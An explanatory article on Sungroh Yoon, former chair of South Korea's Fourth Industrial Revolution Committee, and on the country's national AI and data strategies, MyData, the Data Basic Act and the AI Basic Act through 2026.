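# Sungroh Yoon on South Korea's AI strategy and competitiveness

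## Who is Sungroh Yoon, and which national AI strategies has he spoken about?

Sungroh Yoon (윤성로, born 1973) is a professor of electrical and computer engineering and artificial intelligence at Seoul National University. From 2020 to 2022 he chaired the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which coordinated data and AI policy for President Moon Jae-in's government. "Fourth industrial revolution" was then the usual Korean term for the economic changes officials expected from AI, large data sets and fast networks. Most of Yoon's public statements on national AI policy date from his time as chair. Two later presidents have since replaced Moon's strategy with their own. English-language newspapers also spell his name Yoon Sung-ro, Yoon Seong-ro and Yoon Sung-roh.

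### Career

Yoon studied electrical engineering, earning his bachelor's degree at Seoul National University and his master's and doctorate at Stanford University. His doctoral work was on unsupervised machine learning, in which a program looks for structure in unlabelled data, according to NordTalks' *Sungroh Yoon*, a speaker biography from his years as chair. He stayed at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher in electrical engineering and genetics, worked as a senior engineer at Intel, and taught at Korea University from 2007 to 2012 before moving to Seoul National University. His laboratory's staff page, Seoul National University's *People*, also lists a year as visiting professor of neuroscience at Stanford (2016–2017) and a term as associate dean of engineering (2019–2021), which overlapped with his first year as committee chair.

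The laboratory works on data science and AI. Its students list research topics including large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), medical AI, the analysis of industrial time series, and models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. Former members have gone to companies including Samsung, SK hynix, Hyundai, Naver, Nvidia and Meta.

Since 2025 Yoon has also helped carry out national policy. In June 2025 the government launched a project to build a Korean foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The project is part of a wider push for sovereign AI, meaning models and infrastructure that a country builds and controls itself. Computer Weekly describes Korea's ambition as covering the whole chain from AI chips and data centres to models and services. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model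 project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the project aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models.

The government first chose five teams to compete, including a consortium led by SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator. SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Selected for MSIT Project* lists Yoon as one of the consortium's four professors from Seoul National University. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the science ministry had cut the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. All three companies employ former members of Yoon's laboratory. Yoon has therefore given his recent views on whether South Korea should build its own models as a participant in the contest, with colleagues and former students on all three teams.

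### The committee he chaired

Moon's government set up the Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee in 2017, directly under the president, to deliberate on national strategy and coordinate policy between ministries. The Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced that the committee would become the lead body for AI. It would get ministries working together, support and periodically evaluate their follow-up plans, check and manage the resources for those plans, and lead public discussion of contested regulations. Each ministry would write and carry out its own action plans, and the strategy's annex puts specific ministries in charge of tasks ranging from opening public data to designing AI chips.

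Moon announced Yoon's appointment on 13 February 2020, for a first term of one year. Ryu reports in *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair* that the president's spokesman called Yoon a leading authority on AI and big data with long experience of joint work between universities and industry, and said he expected Yoon to push regulatory reform. At his first press conference, on 19 February, Yoon said the committee would concentrate on AI in its new role as the "AI National Committee". He responded to the charge that the committee existed in name only by saying, "We will improve through close cooperation with the government," in the translation given by Bu in *Yoon Sung-ro "Committed to Regulatory Innovation"*. He named the president's digital innovation secretary and the Ministry of Science and ICT as partners.

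Two months later, in April 2020, the committee conceded much of the charge in a review of its first two terms. It credited itself with building the social consensus behind the Three Data Acts, the privacy and credit laws that parliament had just amended to allow wider use of data. But it acknowledged that it had failed to lead discussion of sensitive disputes, such as the one over Tada, a van-hailing service whose executives had gone on trial, and that it had not significantly driven "substantive changes in government policies". Bu set out the remedy in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function*. The committee would still only advise, but it would make recommendations two or three times a year instead of once, and early enough for ministries to draft their policies afterwards.

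Yoon could do little on his own authority, as an episode in May 2020 shows. Companies were complaining that the draft enforcement decree for the amended data laws would obstruct the use of data that the laws were meant to allow. Cho reported in *Controversy Over Obstructive Enforcement Decree* that Yoon met industry representatives and offered to take their views to the government and, if necessary, arrange a discussion at one of the committee's "hackathons".

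The committee's standing changed early in 2021, when the government made the prime minister co-chair alongside Yoon and reorganised it as a "control tower" for national data policy, the Korean phrase for a lead coordinating body. At the first meeting after the change, on 17 February, Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun promised that tax, health and education data in high demand would become available within the year, and told ministries to prepare for data trading, according to Son (2021), in *Jung Sye-kyun "Opening Public Data"*. Yoon could not have made these commitments alone. That month the committee also approved the Korea Data 119 Project, its national plan for data.

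The committee's membership also changed. Bu reported in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* that the committee that took office in March 2020 had 26 members, 20 of them private and six from government. Its successor of May 2021 had 34 members, whom Koo listed in *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term* as the two co-chairs, 19 private members and 13 from government. The announcement stressed that a higher proportion of the private members were data and AI specialists from industry, but the larger change was in government seats, which more than doubled while private seats fell by one. This was probably the more useful reform, because the committee's main weakness was its limited influence over the ministries.

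In July 2022, two months after President Yoon Suk Yeol took office, his science minister reported a plan to abolish the committee as part of a reduction in the number of advisory bodies, according to Kim in *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*. Sungroh Yoon had wanted a lasting body to succeed it.

### Moon's strategy, 2019

The strategy that Yoon took over in 2020 was two months old. Moon had announced its outline at a developers' conference in October 2019, promising to "approve first, regulate later", and his government adopted the full version that December. It contained 100 tasks under nine headings, which ranged from computing infrastructure and startups to job security and AI ethics. Companies were to be the main players, with the state in support. Its main targets came with a starting point and a date:

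| Measure | Position in 2019 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology, relative to the United States | 82% | 95% |
| World ranking for digital competitiveness | 10th | 3rd |
| World ranking for regulatory environment | 26th | top 5 |
| Kinds of data open on big data platforms | 1,500 | 45,000 |
| World ranking for quality of life | 30th | top 10 |

The government said the economic effect could reach 455 trillion won, citing the consultancy McKinsey and a Korean state research institute. But the draft budget for 2020 allotted only 1.7 trillion won to data, networks and AI together, about 50% more than in 2019, and a regional AI cluster in Gwangju was to cost 393.9 billion won over five years. In July 2020, while Yoon was chair, Moon added the Digital New Deal, a programme of public investment in data, networks and AI that was part of his government's response to the pandemic recession.

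### President Yoon Suk Yeol's committee, 2024

For two years after the decision to abolish Moon's committee, no presidential body focused mainly on AI. During that period, in April 2024, the Ministry of Science and ICT formed a council of officials, executives and researchers to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Success would be worth 310 trillion won a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'*.

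President Yoon Suk Yeol launched his National AI Committee on 26 September 2024, in the Seoul hotel where the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He chaired the committee. Its other members were 30 private experts, ten ministers and two senior officials from the presidential staff, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Oh Hye-yeon, a computer scientist at the research university KAIST, had served on the earlier committee during both of Sungroh Yoon's terms as its head, and chaired the new one's subcommittee on safety and trust.

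The president set 2027 as the date for reaching the top three. According to the English text of The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*, he argued that this was "not impossible" because experts already counted South Korea among six AI powers, with the United States, China, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom. The goal is hard to check because the 2024 launch, unlike Moon's strategy, did not tie it to published rankings. The main concrete project was a National AI Computing Center, to be financed jointly by the state and private investors. The official account does not give the amount of the state's share.

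### President Lee Jae Myung's committee and action plan, 2025–2028

President Lee Jae Myung kept the top-three goal when he took office in June 2025. To pursue it, his decree of 4 September 2025 replaced the 2024 committee with a National AI Strategy Committee, which the president also chairs. The law firm Shin & Kim compared the two in *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). Membership rose from 45 to 50, and five more ministers joined, including those for defence and health. A vice chair from the private sector now works full time. In the firm's reading, the old committee mostly gave advice. The new one can also coordinate policies and projects between ministries and check whether they have carried them out. Moon's government had given its own committee much the same duties in 2019.

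At the launch on 8 September, Lee called the top-three goal "a core survival strategy", as translated by Financial News in *President Lee* (2025). The government also changed the terms for the computing centre, which President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration had left unfinished. It raised the ceiling on private ownership from 49 percent to more than 70 percent and dropped a rule that half the chips be Korean. The centre was to have 15,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models) by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched*.

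The full programme followed in February 2026 in the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the Korea AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. It has three pillars (an AI industry, the use of AI across the economy and government, and a contribution to a global "AI basic society"), 12 fields, 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation has a responsible ministry and a deadline, and more than four fifths are due before the end of 2026. Under the plan, the science ministry is to secure at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028, two years ahead of the earlier schedule. The plan also calls for a world-class general-purpose model of the country's own and a national institute for superintelligence research. It aims for South Korea to be among the top three in AI technology by 2030, three years later than President Yoon Suk Yeol's deadline of 2027.

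The strategy's total budget is less clear. Parameter's *South Korea unveils $72B AI strategy with new national committee* reports a long-term government commitment of 100 trillion won, about 72 billion dollars, but the summary of the action plan gives no total, so the figure is better read as an ambition. A firmer figure is the 4.7 trillion won for a separate programme to build a frontier model, one that could rival the world's best. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the foundation model project picks its two finalists, and officials have yet to explain how the two programmes will divide the work.

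The committee reported on its first year in September 2026, and most of the achievements it listed were further strategies, roadmaps and guidelines, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026). Some results were more tangible, such as early work on an AI platform for citizens' complaints and a special law on AI data centres that takes effect in March 2027.

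### The record of his statements

Yoon's public statements cover these three strategies very unevenly. Most of his speeches, press briefings and interviews date from 2020 to 2022, when he spoke for Moon's committee and had reason to defend its programme. The main source since then is a talk he gave as an academic at a university symposium in 2025. His views on data and regulation are therefore much better documented than his views on foundation models, which became a central concern of Korean policy only after he left office.

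Many of Yoon's statements are available in English only as newspaper translations of uneven quality. For example, the "Supreme Threat Council" in the April 2024 headline is the "Supreme Council" in the article itself. The translations are usually reliable for the general sense of his remarks, but an argument that depends on his exact wording needs the Korean original.

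## What did he want South Korea to do with its data?

At the February 2021 meeting that approved the Korea Data 119 Project, Yoon said South Korea had started behind the advanced countries in the past but this time was starting almost level with them. He called the next five years a turning point and said the country's future would depend on how it used data and AI, according to Cha, in *Jung Sye-kyun*.

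At a press briefing that month he urged a faster "transition to a data-based digital economy", Asia Times reported. The committee expected that once ministries opened their data and companies could trade it, public services would improve, people would control their own records, and businesses would become more productive. South Korea had a recent example of combining data in its Covid-19 tracing system, which joined camera, transport, bank card and phone records and cut the time needed to trace a contact from eight hours to ten minutes. But that system relied on epidemic laws that overrode ordinary privacy limits, so a data economy in normal times needed another legal basis.

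The 2020 amendments to the Three Data Acts (the Personal Information Protection Act, the Network Act and the Credit Information Act) provided part of what Yoon wanted. Their main change was to let organisations use pseudonymised data without the person's consent for statistics, scientific research and public archives. Pseudonymised data are personal data altered so that nobody can tie them to a person without additional information. A hospital might replace its patients' names with codes, keep the key to the codes separately, and pass the records to researchers. A year later, Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun admitted to "many uncertainties regarding pseudonymized information", as Son reported, and promised model cases and clearer rules on legal liability.

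### The Korea Data 119 Project

The "119" in the project's name apparently comes from its 11 long-term tasks and nine short-term services, though it is also South Korea's emergency number for fire and ambulance services. The committee identified three obstacles and proposed a remedy for each.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Examples from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Available data did not suit companies' needs | A data market organised around what companies want | Opening core data that agencies still kept closed, raising quality, supporting data purchases |
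| Agencies collected and used data separately | One data policy system across government | A chief data officer in every ministry, government work redesigned around data |
| Few services used the data | Services that people would want and then demand more of | An app for personal health records, automatic insurance claims, AI lessons for schoolchildren |

Companies complained that agencies followed different standards, supplied data irregularly and published most of it in forms that computers could not read. They also wanted the state to buy data from them. In July 2021 the committee approved 12 measures to address these complaints, including a separate budget item for data purchases, a standard contract and pricing rules that respect market prices. Koo reports in *Public Institutions Lead Fair Data Purchases* that Yoon called the result "a meaningful achievement" because it answered data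 companies' demand for appropriate prices.

The chief data officers were the main remedy for the second obstacle. Each would direct how a ministry collected, managed, analysed and used its data. The government planned to have them in place by April 2021 and later extend the system to cities and provinces. Yoon told the February meeting that there was "hardly any" task in the plan that one ministry could solve alone.

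The integrated data map was a shared catalogue. Cha reported in *MyData Full-Scale Promotion* that its first version would link 16 big data platforms that public bodies and companies ran jointly. A startup looking for bus passenger figures, for example, could search all 16 at once and find either the file or an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one computer system to request data from another. For the search to work, the platforms had to describe their data in the same way, including its source and update schedule.

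Asia Times observed that officials at the February briefing had given neither a timeline nor a budget for these ambitions. The criticism is right about the budget, because the Digital New Deal had its own funds but the officials did not say how much the project would receive. It is somewhat too sweeping about the timeline, because the health records app was due that month and the first chief data officers by April. The larger tasks, such as linking the platforms and raising data quality, had no deadlines.

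The government did much better at publishing data than at helping people find and use it. The OECD's *Improving data governance, sharing, and use*, a review of South Korea's digital government, ranks the country first among OECD members for open data. South Korea publishes 81 percent of the datasets that the OECD considers most valuable, compared with an average of 47 percent. Every public institution now has a data officer, which the OECD regards as good practice. But eight of the 13 institutions the OECD surveyed said that one of their three main barriers was a lack of information about available datasets, which the map was supposed to provide.

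Users outside government had similar trouble. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Functional requirement for integrated data platorm infrastructure in boosting nationwide data ecosystem* that South Korea had accumulated a lot of data but users still could not reliably get what they needed in time. Their judgement carries weight because they worked at the National Information Society Agency, one of the bodies responsible for standardising the platforms' descriptions. They proposed another platform to search and connect the existing ones.

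### How MyData works

MyData covers the records that banks, hospitals and phone companies hold about individuals, which opening public data does little to make available. It gives people the right to have their data sent from one organisation to another of their choice. In finance, its legal basis is the amended Credit Information Act.

Suppose a woman has a current account and a loan at one bank and wants another firm's budgeting app to show all her finances together.

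1. She signs up with the app. The firm behind it needs a licence from the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, and at least 500 million won in capital, according to Asia Economy's *Data Brokerage and Trading Alone Will Not Qualify for MyData Business Approval*.
2. She proves her identity and asks for her records to go to the app. The consent that counts is hers.
3. The bank must, in principle, send all the data she has requested. It cannot keep them back to hold on to a customer.
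4. The records travel from the bank's computers to the app's through an API.
5. She can check which data she has shared and withdraw her consent.

The app can then show her assets and debts on one screen, and may suggest a cheaper loan. Banks can also receive records. In a pilot service, loan applicants had the necessary official documents sent to the bank as a package.

The fourth step caused much of the argument. Before MyData, finance apps commonly logged in with the customer's credentials and copied the data, a practice known as scraping. An API is more orderly, but someone has to decide what data it sends. A budgeting app can do little with only the amount of each card payment. Including the shop's name makes the app more useful but also reveals far more about the customer. Firms that hold a lot of data have reason to share less than newcomers want.

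Yoon said the core issue was how far and in what form to open this "gate of information". He wanted a task force of the interested parties to decide this together. Agreement was slow even within one industry. Committee member Kim Tae-hoon said finance had needed about two years to standardise its data (Cha, *Steps Toward the 'World's First'... Korea's MyData Takes Flight (Comprehensive)*).

### The June 2021 plan and its forecast

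On 11 June 2021 the committee approved a plan to extend MyData beyond finance. The public sector, health care and telecommunications would start joining in the second half of the year. Large companies would have to open their data first, and fees and intermediary systems would make participation easier. The committee also wanted the Personal Information Protection Act to include a general right to transfer data, so that MyData would no longer depend on separate laws for each industry.

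Kim Tae-hoon called the scheme the widest in the world because it covered eight kinds of financial business, while Europe's right extended only to bank account details. His comparison overstates the difference. The European Union's open banking rules centre on payment accounts, but its general privacy law has included a broader right to data portability since 2018.

The expansion took longer than planned. Parliament added the general right in 2023, and the privacy regulator then chose ten sectors to start with. In early 2025, a news digest from the insurance industry's data institute, KIDI (2025), still described the right as about to take effect. The public sector moved faster. People can now have data from more than 139 types of public service sent to agencies and essential service providers such as banks.

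In finance, MyData became a mass service with fewer providers than expected. In September 2021, the press reported that about 100 firms were likely to enter by the end of that year. There were 69 in February 2024, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces a Plan for MyData 2.0 in Financial Services* (2024), and 57 by August 2026. Financial News, in *We Will Ease Regulations on AI Adoption* (2026), reports 189.99 million users and 1.6 trillion data transfers. The user figure is several times South Korea's population, so it must count people once for each service they joined, and it doesn't show how many people use MyData. Development Asia's *Transforming the Republic of Korea's Banking Industry Through MyData 2.0* describes the banks' MyData services as having low market share and profitability.

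The June 2021 plan came with a forecast that the data industry would be worth about 43 trillion won by 2025. A year earlier, officials had given a figure of about 33 trillion, as reported in Asia Economy's *Adding Insult to Injury... No Skilled Professionals Either*. The industry had reached 20 trillion won in 2020, according to Cha's *Domestic Data Industry Market Reaches 20 Trillion Won*. By 2022 it was worth just over 25 trillion, after growing by an average of 11.9 percent a year, according to the science ministry survey reported in KED Global's *S.Korea's data market is estimated at $19 bn last year* (2023).

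At that rate the industry would have been worth about 35 trillion won in 2025, close to the older forecast but almost a fifth below the newer one of 43 trillion. It would have had to grow by about 20 percent a year from 2022 to reach 43 trillion. The industry did grow quickly, but the newer forecast was very probably too high.

### Privacy and the fear of leaks

Yoon gave his fullest defence of MyData on 29 September 2021, two months before the financial service was due to start, in an interview with Cha titled *MyData, a solution to challenges in the 4th Industrial Revolution era*. He accepted that using data and protecting personal information "inevitably conflict", but called MyData "a clever solution that can resolve this within the framework of the law" (quotations translated). He argued that MyData lets people decide who gets their data, so a firm can use a person's records without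 violating her rights if she wants the firm to have them.

Civic groups feared data leaks. Yoon said he understood the concern but thought penalties for violations and protective measures could address it. "It is problematic not to utilize it just because it is scary," he said. He added that the Personal Information Protection Act would take precedence over the new Data Basic Act on matters of personal information.

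This argument is incomplete because consent determines who may authorise a transfer but does not make the data safer. After each transfer, two firms hold records that only one held before. Whether the argument answers the civic groups therefore depends on how well the penalties and protections work.

The government has since strengthened both. The OECD says recent reforms gave the privacy regulator a stronger role in enforcement and limited the use of national identity numbers to match records. But leaks have continued. By 2025, according to KIDI, the finance ministry had decided to give public bodies that leaked data a score of zero on that item in their annual evaluation, because it considered leaks too frequent and punishments too light. In the same year hackers took data on more than 20 million SK Telecom subscribers, for which the privacy regulator fined the company about 135 billion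 won, and the online retailer Coupang disclosed a leak affecting more than 30 million accounts. Neither breach came through MyData, but they suggest that Yoon was too confident in protective measures, since both companies had ample money to spend on security.

Consent has also proved to be a weak point. The committee saw the problem in February 2021, when it discussed grading consent forms like traffic lights and letting firms collect data essential to a contract without asking for consent. Five years later the financial regulator was again revising the consent rules. An unnamed financial industry official told Financial News that "consent in name only" harmed consumers while firms used it to escape responsibility. The official also wanted rules that suited firms' business models, but the complaint is central to Yoon's case, which works only if people understand what they agree to.

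Since February 2026, customers have been able to consent once and have a MyData firm apply for lower loan rates on their behalf from then on, according to Asia Economy's *One-Time Consent, Automatic Application*. The regulator wants AI agents to take on more such tasks, such as applying for debt adjustment.

Outside MyData, the conflict Yoon described remains. Public agencies told the OECD that stricter privacy rules had made it harder to combine datasets containing personal information, and that they needed help with pseudonymisation.

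Yoon was more guarded about teenagers' data. The regulator's guidelines at the time barred teenagers aged 14 and over from having their data sent to for-profit MyData firms. He explained the disagreement without clearly taking a side, saying that the government was being cautious on a sensitive matter, teenagers were open to new financial services, and companies wanted future customers. The regulator later compromised. DigitalToday reported that KB Kookmin Bank has lowered its minimum age from 19 to 14 under the revised rules, but collects only limited information from teenagers, such as bank and card data.

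### The Data Basic Act

Parliament had passed the Data Basic Act shortly before the interview. Yoon said the Three Data Acts had opened the discussion about a data industry, and the new law laid the foundation for promoting one. He expected it to create business in processing, valuing and trading data. He said much depended on follow-up work, and that the government should take expert advice on valuing data, trading it, controlling its quality and settling disputes.

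The law requires a national plan for the data industry every three years and makes firms that trade or analyse data register with the government. According to Asia Economy, it also set up a National Data Policy Committee under the prime minister. Hwang (2022) told a World Bank audience in *Korea's Data Ecosystem* that this committee was due to start in April 2022. It began work in September, after the new government had decided to abolish Yoon's committee.

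It conceded in its first plan, for 2023 to 2025, that good data were still scarce and that private companies were slow to enter the market, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Invest 710 Billion Won to Lead 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*. Companies had made much the same complaints to Yoon's committee in 2021. Responsibility for data was also still divided between ministries in 2026, with the science ministry in charge of private-sector and AI data and the interior ministry in charge of opening public data, DigitalToday reported, and the government was setting up another body under the prime minister to coordinate them.

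## How did he divide the work between the state, companies and regulators?

Yoon wanted companies to say which rules stood in their way, ministries to write better ones, and his committee to bring the two together. This followed the government's principle. Cha reported that Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun said in February 2021 that the private sector should lead the data economy while the state laid the institutional foundation. The committee could only advise, so it depended on getting the parties to a dispute to agree.

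### The hackathon

In 2017, before Yoon's time, the committee borrowed the word "hackathon", normally a short event where programmers build something together, for a kind of negotiation. Officials, companies, civic groups and outside experts met for a day or two to work out a position on a disputed rule that all of them could accept. The outcome was not binding, and the ministries still had to turn it into a decree or a bill.

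According to Cha, in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee, '4 Years of Moon Jae-in Government'*, the committee later credited the hackathon with laying the groundwork for the Three Data Acts. This is plausible, because participants at a February 2018 session agreed to distinguish personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data, and the 2020 amendments are based on that distinction.

The format's weakness was that anyone content with the existing rules could stay away, as taxi groups did when the committee took up ride-hailing in 2018. Yoon inherited that dispute, which had come to centre on the ride-hailing service Tada. He said in February 2020 that Tada needed to coexist with existing industries, but the next month parliament passed a law that ended its original service.

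The government still planned to rely more on the hackathon. Asia Economy reported in February 2020 that officials would use it and new mediation committees to resolve four major disputes between interest groups. According to Bu, the committee said in April that it would tie the hackathon more closely to the ministries and appoint a data ombudsman.

### The decree dispute of May 2020

The quarrel over the enforcement decree of the Personal Information Protection Act was an early test for Yoon. The amended law let a company use personal data for a further purpose without asking for consent again, and the draft decree set four conditions for doing so:

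- The new use had to be substantially related to the original purpose.
- People had to be able to foresee it.
- It could not harm the interests of third parties.
- The company had to pseudonymise the data.

An online shop that wanted to use its customers' delivery addresses to plan a new warehouse would have had to meet all four conditions. Companies complained that terms such as "substantially related" were vague and that the draft was much stricter than the European Union's privacy law. The comparison is fair on this point, because companies only have to weigh similar considerations under the European law. Companies also objected to limits on which institutions could combine datasets, and to differences between this decree and the one for credit data.

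Yoon heard these complaints on 28 May from the three mobile operators, the internet companies Naver and Kakao, and other data businesses. He had already met the financial sector, and he planned meetings on medical and retail data before the full committee discussed the results in June. Cho quotes him as offering to be "a channel" to the government, with a hackathon if necessary.

The decree that took effect that August gave companies much of what they wanted on further use. It turned the four conditions into factors for a company to consider and allowed encryption as an alternative to pseudonymisation. It is hard to say how much Yoon contributed, because companies could also comment on the draft directly.

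The link between discussion and law is clearer for the committee's ninth hackathon. Its participants agreed on plans to reform consent rules and to introduce a general right to transfer personal data. The full committee took up both plans in February 2021, and parliament added the transfer right to the law two years later.

### The data committee of 2021

In early 2021 Yoon's committee set up a standing forum for such questions, the Data Special Committee. It had 50 members, 26 from the private sector and 24 from government and public bodies. Its five subcommittees covered general policy, the production and opening of data, trading, protection and use, and MyData. A proposal from the private members went to a joint meeting with officials, then back to ministries and experts for comment, and finally to the full committee for a decision.

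This process could work quickly. On 27 April, the members discussed how to keep data platforms supplied and in use, according to Cha's *4th Committee Holds 2nd Data Special Committee Meeting... Discussing Data Utilization Plans*. Cha reported in *Steps Toward the 'World's First'... Korea's MyData Takes Flight* that the full committee approved measures on the subject on 11 June.

The April agenda also included harder items. Eight months after the amended data laws took effect, companies and researchers were using pseudonymised data far less than expected, so softening the decree had not been enough. The health ministry presented a plan, running until 2035, to standardise medical data.

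A legal task force, which was to meet monthly, looked for laws that kept data closed. Its members were four professors and a lawyer from a commercial firm, and its chair, Ko Hak-su of Seoul National University, later headed the privacy regulator. Companies particularly wanted business registration numbers and court rulings. Cha reports in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee Launches Data Opening and Utilization Legal System* that the task force also planned to examine confidentiality and purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose it collected them for. Purpose limitation is one of the main protections in privacy law, and treating it as a possible obstacle suggests that the task force started from the interests of data users.

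The task force that Yoon proposed for MyData's interfaces followed the same approach. He told Cha in September 2021 that he wanted stakeholders to settle the matter "rather than one side deciding unilaterally" (translated). The case for this is strong, since banks know what their systems can supply and app developers know what their services need. But both have a commercial interest in the outcome, and Yoon did not say who would represent the customers whose records were at issue.

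### His view of regulation

Yoon was more willing to take a side on regulation in general. At his first press conference, in February 2020, he compared innovation to a locomotive, which nobody would manage to build if the rules for passengers came first. He also said that "when performing CPR, one does not worry about broken ribs", in the translation given by Bu. He announced a team within the committee to improve regulation. The CPR comparison is weaker than the locomotive one because the patient whose ribs are broken is also the person CPR is meant to save, whereas the people a new technology harms may not be the ones who benefit from it.

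He gave a more concrete example at the February 2021 briefing on the Korea Data 119 Project. His laboratory researched drone control at a campus beside a mountain, where getting permission for a flight took a month. "It is not a research-friendly environment," he said. He blamed heavy regulation for South Korea's low profile in drone delivery and self-driving cars, while acknowledging that both affect the public. A month's wait slows research that depends on repeated test flights. But the delay came from airspace rules, which are strict in Seoul largely for military reasons, so it is weak evidence about how to regulate AI.

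Yoon preferred guidelines to laws for AI itself. The government had announced ethical guidelines for researchers and developers at the end of 2020, and he stressed that these were not enforceable. "We do not want to impose extra regulations," he told reporters, according to Asia Times. He wanted general guidelines for all AI and separate ones for each sector, which makes sense because uses of AI vary as widely as pop stars' avatars and military drones.

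Yoon did not oppose all legislation. His committee had helped draw up a roadmap for reforming AI law, and in March 2021 the science ministry set up a group to carry out such reforms. Vice Minister Jang Seok-young said the group was meant to create a legal foundation for AI to spread through society and industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accelerating AI Legislation Reforms*. At that stage, the government saw AI law mainly as a way to remove obstacles.

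### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, according to the OECD. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. They combine support for the industry with duties for three kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and label output that they could mistake for the real thing |
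| High-impact AI, such as systems that screen loan applications | Give users advance notice, manage risks, explain results, keep records and provide human oversight |
| Large advanced models | Identify, assess and reduce risks |

The criteria for the last group include more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative, for example if they average a million daily users there. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check these duties before entering the market.

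All these duties are legally binding, but enforcement has barely begun. A company that fails to label generative AI could be fined up to 30 million won, about 20,400 dollars, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. For at least the first year, however, the science ministry is generally holding off on fines and investigations unless a case involves serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend this grace period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

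Breaking the Act's rules can lead to a fine, which is the main departure from Yoon's 2021 position. The Act's structure is closer to what he wanted, with common rules for all generative AI and heavier duties in sensitive fields, and the ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". His locomotive argument is also much weaker now, because generative AI was already in wide use when the Act took effect. Yoon has made no known public comment on the Act. As a member of SK Telecom's consortium, he now has a professional interest in how the Act treats developers.

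Critics disagree about whether the Act goes too far. Before the decree was final, the US think tank ITIF, whose view is close to the one Yoon held in 2021, objected that the definitions covered ordinary tools and that the labelling and computing thresholds were blunt. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) also argues that regulators should judge how systems perform instead of asking firms for reports on their procedures. However, Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an international association for AI ethics, told Pressian in December 2026 that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China, and called for a lead body concerned with safety.

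Members of parliament have also proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine bills to amend it, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would drop the labelling duty where AI has only helped with simple edits, such as colour correction. A third, from the small Progressive Party, would class AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.

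### Citizens and workers

The Progressive Party's bill addresses part of a wider complaint that policy focused on speed and competitiveness leaves out the people it affects. Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, makes this complaint in *AI Governance and Information Rights*, a 2026 Heinrich Böll Foundation interview. She says the science ministry excluded civil society from drafting the AI Basic Act and did not consult the National Human Rights Commission, although the Act provides for assessments of AI's effect on basic rights. Ynetnews reports that extensive consultation preceded the Act. Both accounts could be true if the ministry consulted mainly companies and experts.

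Chang wants the government to treat AI as social policy as well as industrial policy. She argues that when officials proposed putting care robots in elderly people's homes in the 2026 action plan, they saw it as a way to build the robotics industry and largely overlooked whether it would improve care. She also says the National AI Strategy Committee has very few representatives of citizens and workers. The health minister does have a seat there, so on care her complaint is about influence rather than representation.

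Chang does not mention Yoon, and Yoon has given no known answer to her objection. When the committee's third term began in March 2020, he promised only in general terms to "gather the opinions of all citizens" (Bu's translation). His hackathon method had room for civic groups and so could have met the objection, but the meetings he held on the data decree were with companies and their associations. At the February 2021 briefing, the committee member who spoke about jobs was from SK Telecom and said that AI could take over work people wanted to avoid and that new jobs would follow.

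### The search for a lasting body

Companies had found the committee useful. At the same briefing, another member, the head of the financial technology firm Lendit, said she had not known whom to approach about regulatory problems before it existed. In September 2021 Yoon pointed out that the committee was temporary and said the country needed a longer-term organisation to deal with "sharp issues related to data or AI" (translated). Ten months later, the next government decided to abolish the committee.

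The National Data Policy Committee, which first met on 14 September 2022, fulfilled part of his request. It had a firmer basis than Yoon's committee because the Data Basic Act provided for it. The prime minister chaired it, and its members, 15 from government and 15 from the private sector, included Kim Tae-hoon, who had served under Yoon.

The National Data Policy Committee's first agenda also came out of talks with companies such as Naver and Kakao. It had 13 regulatory changes, eight on data and five on new industries, according to Oh, in *'National Data Policy Committee' Launched... Driving New Industry Growth Through Public-Private Synergy*. One would let telecoms and medical companies receive public MyData records. Another would allow delivery robots on pavements, a change similar to those Yoon had wanted for drones.

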